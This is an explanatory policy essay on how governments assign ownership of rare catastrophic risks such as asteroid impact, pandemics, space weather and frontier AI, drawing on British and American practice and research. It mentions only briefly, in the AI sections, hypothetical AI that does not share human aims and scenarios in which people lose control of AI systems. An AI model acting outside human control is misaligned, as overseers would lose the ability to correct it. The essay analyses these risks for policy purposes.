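# Catastrophic risks that no agency owned: how asteroid impact and pandemics got a responsible office, and whether AI could

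## What it means for an agency to own a risk

A low-probability, high-consequence hazard is an event that will probably not happen this decade but would do enormous damage if it did. A large asteroid striking the Earth is the textbook example, and others include a severe pandemic and a solar storm strong enough to knock out power grids. Analysts compare such hazards with everyday ones by calculating the expected loss, which is the chance of the event multiplied by the loss it would cause.

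*The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives two figures that can be used to estimate the expected loss from solar disturbances, which can disrupt electricity, aviation and satellites. In 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%. In 2022 the Met Office, the national weather service, estimated that a repeat of the largest solar storm on record, in 1859, would cost the country about £9 billion. If both figures describe the same event, multiplying them gives an expected loss over five years of between £450 million and £2.25 billion. The actual loss would be close to nothing in most five-year periods and about £9 billion in a rare one.

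Estimates for the most extreme hazards rest on judgement, because there are no past losses to calculate from. Toby Ord (2021), in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one from which humanity could never recover) within 100 years at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. Ord is a philosopher, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and other researchers dispute his figure for AI. Although AI is not a low-probability hazard on his numbers, it belongs with the others because nobody has yet lived through a catastrophe of that kind, so officials have no experience to plan from.

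Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, argue that governments developed to deal with foreign armies and domestic crime, and are poorly organized to handle dangers from technology, biology and the environment. A serious hazard is an orphan risk when no government body has the duty, authority and means to manage it. The United States has given two large hazards a designated owner, a body that a law or executive decision names as responsible. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office (PDCO) for asteroid impact in January 2016, and Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in December 2022. In late 2026 the government was reorganizing responsibility for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time.

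### How responsibility reaches an American agency

The firmest way to assign a risk to an agency is by statute, a law passed by Congress. A statute can name the agency and use the word "shall" to require it to act, or "may" to leave the choice to the agency. It can also give the agency power over people outside government, such as the power to inspect a site or refuse a licence. An agency's mandate is the set of duties and powers it holds under a law or order.

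The president can act faster by executive order, a written instruction to executive branch agencies that needs no vote in Congress. An order can only use powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and the next president can revoke it. Agency heads can also reorganise their own staff, which is how NASA opened its asteroid office.

Congress usually funds agencies through laws separate from the statutes that set their duties. These laws, called appropriations, permit an agency to spend a given sum on given purposes, usually for one year at a time. An agency can therefore have a duty but no funds to carry it out, or funds to study a hazard that no law obliges it to manage.

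When a problem involves several agencies, White House staff often try to coordinate the work. Staff at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy call agencies to meetings, settle disputes and draft plans for the president. They do not usually run programmes or regulate companies, and their influence depends heavily on the president's interest in the problem. Sometimes Congress or the White House instead picks a lead agency to coordinate the others, often without the power to command them.

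Most large agencies also have an inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency who reports to its head and to Congress. Inspectors general can investigate and recommend, but they cannot give orders. They also need an assigned duty to audit the agency against. For example, if an agency has a duty to search for asteroids, its inspector general can ask how many it has found and how many it has missed. Without that duty, no inspector general has a failure to report, and the hazard can go unexamined for as long as no agency is responsible for it.

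### Five conditions

None of these instruments amounts to ownership by itself, and the word has no settled legal meaning in Washington. The test below is a working definition for comparing cases. A body owns a risk to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. It has a named duty. A law or executive decision identifies both the body and the hazard, and obliges the body to do something about the danger. A general mission such as protecting public health is too loose, because an agency can fulfil it while ignoring the hazard in question.
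2. It has authority to act, or to direct others who can. The power to invite other agencies to a meeting does not count.
3. It has money and staff for the purpose.
4. Someone must answer for failure: an identifiable official or minister whom a legislature, an auditor or a superior can question about this hazard in particular.
5. The arrangement survives a change of government.

A designated owner may meet only the first of these conditions. Most of them can also be met to different degrees, so two bodies can both meet the funding condition even if one has a hundred times the other's budget.

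Survival is the condition most open to argument, because durability arguably makes an owner better without being part of what ownership is. A night watchman on a one-week contract is still the watchman for that week. For rare hazards, the distinction matters less than it seems to. If an event happens about once a century, an office that lasts a single four-year presidential term has roughly a 4% chance of existing when it happens. Establishing the office by statute helps, since repeal takes another act of Congress, but a statute alone does not keep the office staffed.

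### Orphaned, neglected, fragmented, contested

A badly managed danger often has an owner, even though people tend to say that nobody owns it. A risk is neglected when its owner does little about it, and Britain before Covid-19 comes close to an example. The health department had the lead on pandemics and had a strategy for influenza, which had caused the previous pandemic. Yet Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, Cambridge researchers whose work Ord excerpts, point out that the strategy contained no plan for a lockdown, and that the government's public register of risks put the toll from "emerging infectious diseases" at up to 100 deaths.

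A risk is fragmented when several bodies each own part of it and none owns the whole. Severe space weather is an example in the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, a list of who leads on which emergency, last updated in August 2023. The Met Office assesses the risk. The science department handles the effects on satellites, the transport department handles those on aviation, and the energy department handles those on the electricity network in Great Britain. Northern Ireland's government is responsible for its own network. Each of these assignments makes sense, but a storm would affect satellites, aviation and electricity in the same week.

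When a risk is contested, several bodies want responsibility for it, perhaps for the budget or standing that comes with it, and each can obstruct the others. In Britain, when it is unclear who should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, advises the prime minister on which department to choose and leads where necessary until one is chosen. The same rule applies when no department wants to lead.

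The labels matter because the remedies differ. Naming an owner fixes an orphan risk, at least on paper. For a fragmented risk, it may only add another agency unless the new owner can direct the existing ones. A neglected risk already has an owner but lacks money or pressure from above. A contested risk needs a ruling from someone senior to all the claimants. The claimants may well keep their staff and programmes afterwards.

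### Studying, coordinating, regulating

Two agencies can have a mandate for the same hazard and do different work. Studying a hazard means measuring it, estimating its likelihood and perhaps forecasting it. Coordinating a response means getting many organisations to prepare and then act together. Regulating means setting rules for the people whose conduct creates the danger and punishing those who break them.

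The British list explicitly splits these jobs. If a dangerous pathogen escapes from a workplace in England, the Health and Safety Executive leads on regulation and enforcement, while the health department leads the response. If a volcano abroad disrupts air traffic, the Met Office identifies the risk, and the transport department assesses it and deals with the consequences.

Rules cannot control the Sun or an asteroid. At most, they can require that whatever a natural hazard would hit be built to withstand it. The National Audit Office notes, for example, that the electricity transmission company National Grid has since 2003 required new transformers to withstand the currents that solar storms induce. Pathogen laboratories and AI developers, by contrast, can raise or lower the danger through their own decisions. An office that studies asteroids and coordinates a response to them may therefore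 be doing nearly everything an owner could do, but an office with the same powers over AI would have no control over developers' decisions, which are the source of the hazard.

One body need not do all three jobs. The UK Government says that where the owner of a risk also has regulatory duties, ownership must not interfere with its independence as a regulator. This makes sense, because an official who has promised ministers that a risk is under control is badly placed to judge impartially whether a company has broken the rules. But somebody must hold the regulatory power, and an owner without it needs a way to get the regulator to act.

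### Britain's lead departments

Britain tries to avoid leaving serious risks without an owner by naming one for each in advance. The practice goes back at least to the early 2000s. Lord Macdonald (2002), answering for the government in the House of Lords, called it essential to be "clear in advance which department will be in the lead", and said ministers had an up-to-date list of pre-nominated leads. The Cabinet Office's public guidance, now titled *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), has been online since January 2011.

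The system starts from the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified catalogue of the most serious acute risks to the country, and its public version, the National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office designates a lead government department for each risk, usually the one that already makes policy on it. The Treasury, for instance, leads on disruption to financial services. The 2023 list of lead departments covers more than forty types of emergency and has separate columns for assessing the risk, for preventing and responding to it, and for recovery, so different departments can lead at different stages. The environment department leads the response to floods in England, and the department for local government leads the recovery. In each department, the senior civil servant answers to the minister, who answers to Parliament.

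This looks strong on two of the five conditions, duty and having someone to answer for failure. Space weather shows how the others can fail in practice. The energy department coordinated the government's work on it without being formally made the overall lead. The science department began to take over in April 2025, and the transfer became formal that December. The energy department told the National Audit Office that, as coordinator, it had struggled to get senior officials to attend its steering group regularly. When it asked other departments in 2023 and 2024 how they planned to respond to a storm, it received few answers, and it had no means of compelling them to help.

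Funding was also unclear. Lead departments don't automatically get extra money when they take on a risk, and the government's 2021 space weather strategy made 12 commitments without estimating their cost or setting a target for how resilient the country should become. The auditors could identify particular sums, such as £6.7 million in 2025–26 for the Met Office's forecasting centre and about £300 million committed so far to Vigil, a European satellite due for launch in 2031, but the government did not know its total spending. This is partly excusable, because many protections against solar storms also protect against other risks, but without a total Parliament can't judge whether the lead department has enough money.

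The practice has nonetheless lasted through several changes of governing party, even though no statute assigns each risk to a department. The main law in the field, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, sets out the duties of local responders and provides emergency powers. An administrative habit can evidently last if every new government finds it useful. Individual assignments tend to change, though, when prime ministers rearrange departments. The 2023 list includes the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, a name the government dropped in 2024.

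Markson (2025) reported in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* that the official Covid-19 Inquiry had called on the government to abolish lead departments for whole-system emergencies, which affect every part of national life at once. The UK Government (2025) declined. It agreed that the centre of government should be more directive in such emergencies, but argued that departments have the expertise and the working relationships with their sectors, and that duplicating these at the centre would confuse people about whom to call. On this view, in a national power cut, the energy department should work with the grid operator to restore supply while the Cabinet Office coordinates everyone else.

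As a compromise, the Cabinet Office now co-leads on each whole-system risk. It has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds at which it takes over the response. Other risks remain under the older arrangement. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report the Cabinet Office published that July, every risk in the national assessment has a lead department, which estimates its impact and its likelihood over the next two to five years. Panels of outside experts review these estimates. The COBR Directorate, a Cabinet Office unit formed in 2025, runs the whole system.

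Until very recently, departments had little guidance on what good ownership looked like. The guidance for lead departments dated from 2004 and set no minimum standards. The government promised new written expectations by the end of 2025, and then by the summer of 2026. The Cabinet Office published its *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) on 26 November and withdrew the 2004 guidance the same day. The new document is meant to give departments a common baseline for assessing themselves, and it also covers what the lead department should expect from other departments. That second part is directly relevant to the energy department's unanswered letters, but the document is guidance and gives the lead no new legal power.

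Ten days earlier, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) had described British resilience planning as a mass of committees and strategies that often overlapped or duplicated one another, and had named leadership as what was missing. Its proposals, summarized in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), include a Cabinet minister responsible solely for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer of the highest civil service rank.

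This system only partly covers AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a February answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Jarvis (2026) said that the 2025 National Risk Register treats the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, one that builds over the medium to long term. Lead departments own the acute risks in the national assessment. The science department keeps a separate register of AI risks, including scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. Keeping this register is a way to study those risks, and it could become the basis for a duty to prevent them, but it does not yet create one.

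### The proposal for eight risk ownership units

In 2021, while ministers were focused on Covid-19, Ord wrote a paper on how to reform the British system from within. He borrowed its structure from the three lines of defence used in finance: the business units that manage a risk day to day, a risk office that oversees them, and an independent auditor. In government, the first line would be eight small risk ownership units inside existing departments.

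| Unit | Proposed home | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Business department | 3 | £260,000 |
| Biological security | Health department or the new public health institute | 6 | £514,000 |
| Extreme climate change | Business or environment department | 3 | £259,000 |
| Defence and cybersecurity | Ministry of Defence | 3 | £272,000 |
| Electrical grid | Business department or Cabinet Office | 2 | £182,000 |
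| Extreme risks research | UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder | 3 | £248,000 |
| Extreme risk management | Cabinet Office or Treasury | 2 | £182,000 |
| International | Foreign Office | 2 | £172,000 |

Ord also wanted a Chief Risk Officer above the departmental units, with power to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account, and a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government to audit and advise. The three lines would cost £4.12 million a year, with another £4.14 million for the officer to spend on first improvements. He insisted that the units belong fully to their departments rather than to the Chief Risk Officer, so that each department would treat the risk as its own responsibility.

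The plan addresses two of the weaknesses the auditors later found in the handling of space weather by assigning named staff to each risk and giving someone senior the job of chasing them. It is weaker on authority. Two of the AI unit's three staff would have spent their time on coordination, and its suggested projects were tracking progress, bringing technical experts into government and providing computing power for research. None of this would have given the unit the power to order a company to stop. The biological unit was to push for the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which means persuading someone else to make a rule. These owners would have had a duty and a modest budget, but would have depended on ministers for anything coercive. The Lords committee's call in 2026 for a Chief Resilience Officer suggests that the gap Ord saw at the top remained five years later.

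### Paying for research without a duty to warn

The research unit in Ord's table is a hard case for the five conditions. Its brief was to produce and commission research on AI and biological risks and on better forecasting. Suppose one of its grant-holders found that a catastrophe was closer and more likely than anyone had thought. The unit would have staff, a budget and perhaps a secure future, and its head would answer to auditors for how well it had spent its grants. But its brief would not require it to tell a minister or the public, so it could stay silent without failing at its job.

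The unit's duty is to do research, so it does not own the hazard. A warning has to reach someone who is prepared to act on it. Scientists publish their findings, and most would raise the alarm without being told to, but neither ensures that anyone is prepared. The Met Office's forecasters can see a geomagnetic storm coming between 18 hours and four days ahead, but they can estimate its intensity accurately only about half an hour before it arrives. That is far too little time to publish a paper, but it may be enough to shut down a vulnerable transformer if the forecaster and the grid operator have agreed beforehand what the message will be.

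A duty to warn brings an agency closer to owning a risk, but it may not be enough. The Met Office issues space weather alerts around the clock and has worked with the electricity industry on forecasts that engineers can use, though the National Audit Office found that other sectors still have trouble interpreting the technical information. It cannot order an airline to ground its aircraft. Under the five conditions, it owns the assessment and forecasting of solar storms but not the hazard as a whole. The British list can record this partial ownership because it has separate columns. NASA was in a similar position when it funded asteroid searches but had no office for planetary defence.

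## Why agencies leave rare catastrophes unclaimed

A hypothetical hazard with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. Yet the chance that it strikes during a four-year presidential term is only about 1 in 2,500, and a civil servant who worked on it for 30 years would have a 99.7% chance of retiring before it happened.

Short terms lead presidents to neglect rare catastrophes only because the political penalty for a disaster is limited. A president can lose an election only once, whether a disaster kills ten thousand people or a hundred million, so the penalty stops growing long before the death toll does. A president who went by expected deaths would take seriously a hazard with a 0.04% chance of killing 100 million people during a four-year term, because its expected toll is 40,000. A flood with a 20% chance of killing 1,000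 people in the same term has an expected toll 200 times smaller, but it is 500 times as likely to ruin the president's reputation.

Most of the victims would also be foreigners. If the deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 4 million of the 100 million would be American, reducing the expected US toll to 400 a year. In *Catastrophic Risk Review*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, the law professor Livermore (2022) describes this as a mismatch of scale between global hazards and national elections. He also finds a mismatch in time. An asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year is negligible over any period that matters to a politician, but over 50,000 years the chance is about 5%. Many of the people an irreversible catastrophe would harm have not been born and, like foreigners, can't vote.

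Livermore adds a psychological cause. People often ignore very small probabilities, and they avoid thinking about grim events they feel unable to prevent. He concedes that people also tend to overestimate dangers they dread or can picture vividly. Psychology alone therefore does not predict which hazards officials will neglect.

### What voters reward

If voters rewarded presidents for preparing, a disaster's low odds would matter less, because presidents would be rewarded even if it never happened. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data from more than 3,000 American counties. They compared the vote in five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief spending, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness spending,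 such as flood control and contingency plans for earthquakes. They also removed national swings and compared each county with itself over time, so permanent differences between counties could not produce the result.

Raising federal disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person increased the president's party's share of the vote there by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

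Preparedness was nonetheless good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million, which saved $7.37 for each dollar spent. Their estimate rises to about $15 per dollar when they include later cycles, assuming that the protection wears out at 6% a year and discounting future savings at 4% a year. This is an average, and they acknowledge that the next dollar would probably save less if the government funds the most urgent projects first.

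It is less clear why voters behave this way. They rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. But only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness if it were paid the same way. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting what happened earlier in the term.

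The study covers ordinary disasters. In 95% of cases, a county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before the election. If voters give no credit for protection against storms and floods they see every few years, they seem even less likely to give it for protection against something nobody alive has seen. Malhotra made a similar extrapolation in Good Authority, a political science publication, attributing America's poor preparation for a mass pandemic largely to politicians' incentives.

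In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short make the main challenge to Healy and Malhotra, who they argue measured election results but not what voters wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also put prevention first in 2023, after attention to Covid-19 had faded.

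Gilens and colleagues also asked people to rate an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had declined to. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's ratings 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

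Hypothetical votes don't commit anyone to spending money, so the researchers looked for real ones. They found 11 measures solely for disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have put the preparedness measures below that average, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that voters refuse to pay for prevention.

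The two studies can both be right. Everyone in the experiment knew what the governor had done, whereas real voters hear about relief because it follows a disaster in the news, and may never hear about a strengthened levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of information explains why voters don't reward preparedness. They also cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, politicians underspend on preparedness partly by mistake, and publicity could help. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, tried a similar approach with Project Impact, which gave 57 communities highly visible grants to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere,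 although they could not rule out other causes.

Voters' distrust of politicians is another possible explanation. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which only politicians know their own motives. Fully rational voters in the model re-elect incumbents at very high rates, even though they are certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. This can happen even if voters are neither short-sighted nor indifferent. But Gilens and colleagues found little sign that worries about corruption drive opinion in practice, since their respondents did not consider the risk of misspent funds an especially good reason to prefer relief to prevention.

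A president deciding what to fund this year can expect little reward from voters for this spending, whether they are indifferent, uninformed or suspicious. Even a major disaster may change this only briefly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but the drop is very large.

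### Why agencies turn down new tasks

Politicians' incentives would matter less if agencies sought out hazards to manage. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads pursue larger budgets and wider mandates because these bring them pay and prestige. If he is right, several agencies should be competing for any risk that no agency owns.

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that even agencies that want to grow often avoid new responsibilities. According to the summary of his argument in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002), agency staff value a shared sense of mission and the freedom to pursue it. An unfamiliar task can dilute that mission, and it brings extra costs, new rivals, more congressional committees to satisfy and more ways to fail. Officials may therefore prefer to turn it down, even if it comes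 with money.

In Wilson's examples, the tasks that agencies didn't want were close to what they already did. The Navy neglected carrying troops and supplies by sea, and the Air Force neglected carrying them by air. A policy consultant who blogs as davekasten cites several more examples from Wilson's book. The Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because its agents could never solve drug trafficking the way they could solve a kidnapping. Social Security Administration staff had willingly worked nights and weekends to serve pensioners, but their morale collapsed when Congress also made them judge who was disabled enough to receive benefits.

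Guarding against a rare catastrophe is an even less attractive task than policing drug trafficking. The FBI could count arrests, but an agency responsible for the hazard in the example would probably go centuries without an event that showed whether its work had made any difference. Some agencies welcome dangerous work. Roberts, writing about the FBI and the CIA, argues that they gain autonomy from tasks that are urgent, secretive or forceful. But watching for something that almost never happens is seldom urgent and rarely calls for force.

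Wilson's theory is hard to test because he gave examples but no rule for predicting which tasks an agency will refuse. Ting points out that Congress gave existing agencies many new tasks between 1924 and 1973, and that they accepted some of them happily. The Forest Service ran a wide range of programmes with great success. Ting also argues that extra costs should not deter an agency if Congress pays for them, and that fear of failure explains little unless we know how Congress punishes failure.

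Wilson's argument explains why agencies don't volunteer for unowned risks, but not why Congress leaves those risks unassigned. Congress can impose a duty on an unwilling agency, as it did when it made the Social Security Administration run disability insurance, which the agency disliked.

It is also unclear what Congress should do about a reluctant agency. Davekasten concludes from Wilson that it may be better to create new agencies that want the work. Ting's mathematical model gives some support to adding the work to an existing agency instead. In the model, a legislature assigns two tasks to one agency or to separate agencies, sets the budgets, and later gives rewards based on which tasks succeed. If it wants more effort on both tasks than the agency would choose, it may do best to combine them, because it can then reserve the largest reward for success at both. This depends on outcomes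 revealing something about effort. With the illustrative hazard, a diligent agency and an idle one would have nearly identical records, so Congress would have to reward something else, such as the number of dangerous objects found or exercises completed.

### Avoiding blame

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the British political scientist Christopher Hood argued that officials often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because the public notices failures more readily than successes. Officials can try to manage the story after something goes wrong, arrange responsibilities beforehand so that others will be blamed, or choose policies that limit their exposure to blame, which may mean not offering a service at all. Defining a mandate narrowly both shifts blame to others and limits exposure to it. For example, a health agency that defines its job as controlling seasonal influenza is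 not responsible for stopping an engineered virus.

FEMA's history fits this account reasonably well. Officials there told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had moved towards relief partly because critics of its response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew focused on its failures to help victims afterwards. Few people had criticized it for neglecting preparation, which might have prevented some of the damage.

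Keeping a mandate narrow does not always protect an agency from blame. Livermore notes that officials can face harsh scrutiny for doing nothing once the harm is visible, as they did after lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan. The tactic works only until the event happens, which may take a few years for a flood but takes 10,000 years on average for the illustrative hazard.

### Why the law rarely examines inaction

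Livermore argues that American law, as it stood in 2022, gave courts and White House reviewers little chance to make agencies explain why they had ignored a hazard. When an agency proposes a major rule, it estimates the costs and benefits and sends its analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that can ask for changes. If no agency proposes a rule on a hazard, OIRA has no analysis to review, however large the benefits of acting might be.

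Courts also treat action and inaction differently. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how federal agencies make rules, requires an agency to gather evidence, give reasons and hear from the public before it acts. Opponents can then sue, and judges can strike down a rule that took years to prepare. The same law lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but Livermore calls this power nearly a dead letter because plaintiffs have so much to prove. An official who does nothing therefore avoids these requirements and most lawsuits.

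Members of the public can petition an agency to make a rule and challenge a refusal in court, though judges usually defer to the agency. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a case that began with such a refusal, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency authority over greenhouse gases. Those petitioners had an agency to petition and a statute to cite, but people concerned about an orphan risk may have neither. In 2022, Livermore found that no agency had taken a leading role on advanced AI or bioengineering as the EPA had on climate. Authority was so unclear that it was hard to name even a default agency to start thinking about the danger.

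Livermore rejects the idea that agencies are naturally overactive. An agency head's salary does not rise with the agency's budget, some appointees arrive intending to shrink the agency, and companies lobby to escape rules at least as readily as they lobby for rules that burden their competitors. If agencies did regulate everything they could, defenders of the existing system could argue that there is no need to examine inaction, because a reviewer who blocks the wasteful rules would leave only the worthwhile ones. Presidents offset some of the bias towards doing nothing by pushing agencies to act on presidential priorities, but a very rare hazard seldom becomes one without a focusing event.

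Livermore proposes a government-wide Catastrophic Risk Review. A president would order it, OIRA would run it with a group drawn from other agencies, and the public would suggest risks and responses. The reviewers would look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs, and would recommend research, new rules or legislation. The proposal has modest precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" urging them to act, including one that pressed the Food and Drug Administration to require trans-fat content on food labels. Barack Obama ordered agencies to review their existing rules, and they identified several hundred changes with projected net savings of billions of dollars.

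The proposal would have reviewers look for unclaimed risks, but it would not by itself give anybody a duty to act on what they found, and a later president could cancel it. Livermore also warns that OIRA is already overstretched, so the review would need its own money from Congress.

### When leaving a hazard unclaimed makes sense

Even so, a government may be right to leave the rarest hazards without a responsible office. Public money and officials' attention are limited, and no government could staff an office for every conceivable catastrophe. The probabilities are often guesses. For some hazards, nobody knows of a measure that would reduce the danger, so an office would have little to do. Spending the money on road safety and ordinary disease instead may save more lives.

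Cost-benefit analysis can test this reply. American agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death by studying what people will pay for safety, or the extra pay they accept for dangerous work. From this they derive the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation put at $11.8 million in 2021. At that price, the 400 American deaths a year expected from the illustrative hazard are a loss of about $4.7 billion a year, and a programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth $47 million a year. If the hazard had a 1 in 10 million chance each year instead, the same programme would be worth $47,000 a year, which would not pay for one member of staff. The reply is sound for some hazards and wrong for others, depending on the probability and on how much anyone can reduce the risk.

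In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, they get a 17% chance of such a catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85% within a decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

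They then estimate that a package of measures, including vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They suppose that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value, that benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of it would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

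The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the available evidence, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, so they have some room for error, but not much. If the true risk were a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove about a third of that risk to break even. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the total is weak evidence of whether that part is good value on its own.

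Shulman and Thornley's case on pandemics is firmer because it can draw on past pandemics. Economists have put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. Shulman and Thornley avoid resting their argument on the value of all future generations because that value could justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive, and they doubt that a democratic government could maintain such a policy.

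Cost-benefit analysis can show that a hazard is worth spending on without showing which agency should be responsible for it or whether it needs a dedicated office. But a government can't claim that neglecting a hazard is a sound use of money until someone has done the calculation, and under the system Livermore describes, that is usually nobody's job. The calculation need not cost much. A unit as small as the one Ord proposed for AI, working on the illustrative hazard, would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by one part in 10,000.

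## How asteroid impact came to have an office, 1980 to 2016

Astronomers had a rough idea of the danger from asteroids long before any government took an interest. In 1941 Fletcher Watson estimated how often asteroids hit the Earth, using the first three that astronomers had seen come close. In 1949 Ralph Baldwin warned, in a book about the Moon, that explosions like those that made the lunar craters could still happen on Earth. Few of their colleagues gave the danger much thought. Then in 1980 Luis Alvarez and others proposed that an impact had covered the planet in dust and killed off the dinosaurs. According to the *Introduction* to NASA's 1992 report on finding dangerous asteroids, significant scientific attention to the hazard began with that proposal.

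The theory did not create a task for any agency. NASA held a workshop on impacts in Colorado in July 1981, but Congress took up the subject only after the asteroid 1989FC passed close to the Earth. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, responded by recommending studies of how to find such objects faster and how to stop one from hitting the Earth, and it took these recommendations to the House science committee. In September 1990 the committee directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on detecting asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them. The committee's reasoning was much like an expected-loss calculation. It argued that a large impact was extremely unlikely, but that the consequences would be so great that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat and prepare.

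### The Spaceguard survey

Morrison's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), the report of the detection workshop, took its name from a project in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. The workshop's 24 members concentrated on near-Earth objects (NEOs) more than 1 km across. An NEO is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. One larger than 1 km hits the Earth between once and several times every million years, with global effects.

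These objects come relatively near the Earth every few years, so astronomers who search for a decade or more can find most of them, usually decades before any collision. Ground-based telescopes with mirrors about 2 metres across would be powerful enough. At the time, fewer than a dozen people worldwide were searching full-time, according to NASA's *History and Current Programs*, another chapter of the report. They were finding a few asteroids a month, and at that rate a nearly complete census would have taken several centuries. NASA's *Overview*, the report's summary chapter, estimated that the proposed network of telescopes would take about 25 years.

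The workshop expected its survey to cut the hazard by at least 75%, either by showing that the large objects would miss Earth or by finding a threatening one in time to deal with it. The survey would also give Congress a measurable result, the number of asteroids in the catalogue.

NASA had carried out the two studies the committee ordered, but it did not yet meet any of the five conditions of ownership. The second workshop, on interception, met at Los Alamos in January 1992, as NASA's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop* records.

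### A comet, a false alarm and a promise

In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter. On 3 August, the House science committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid larger than 1 km that crosses Earth's orbit. The 3 August date comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's 2014 audit, *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*.

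The comet's collision looks like a focusing event (a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws public and political attention to a problem), but it probably strengthened a demand that already existed. Landis, Johnson and Fast write in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that NASA established its search programme "in the wake of" the collision. However, the committee had been asking about asteroids since 1990, and NASA took nearly four years after the collision to commit itself to a target.

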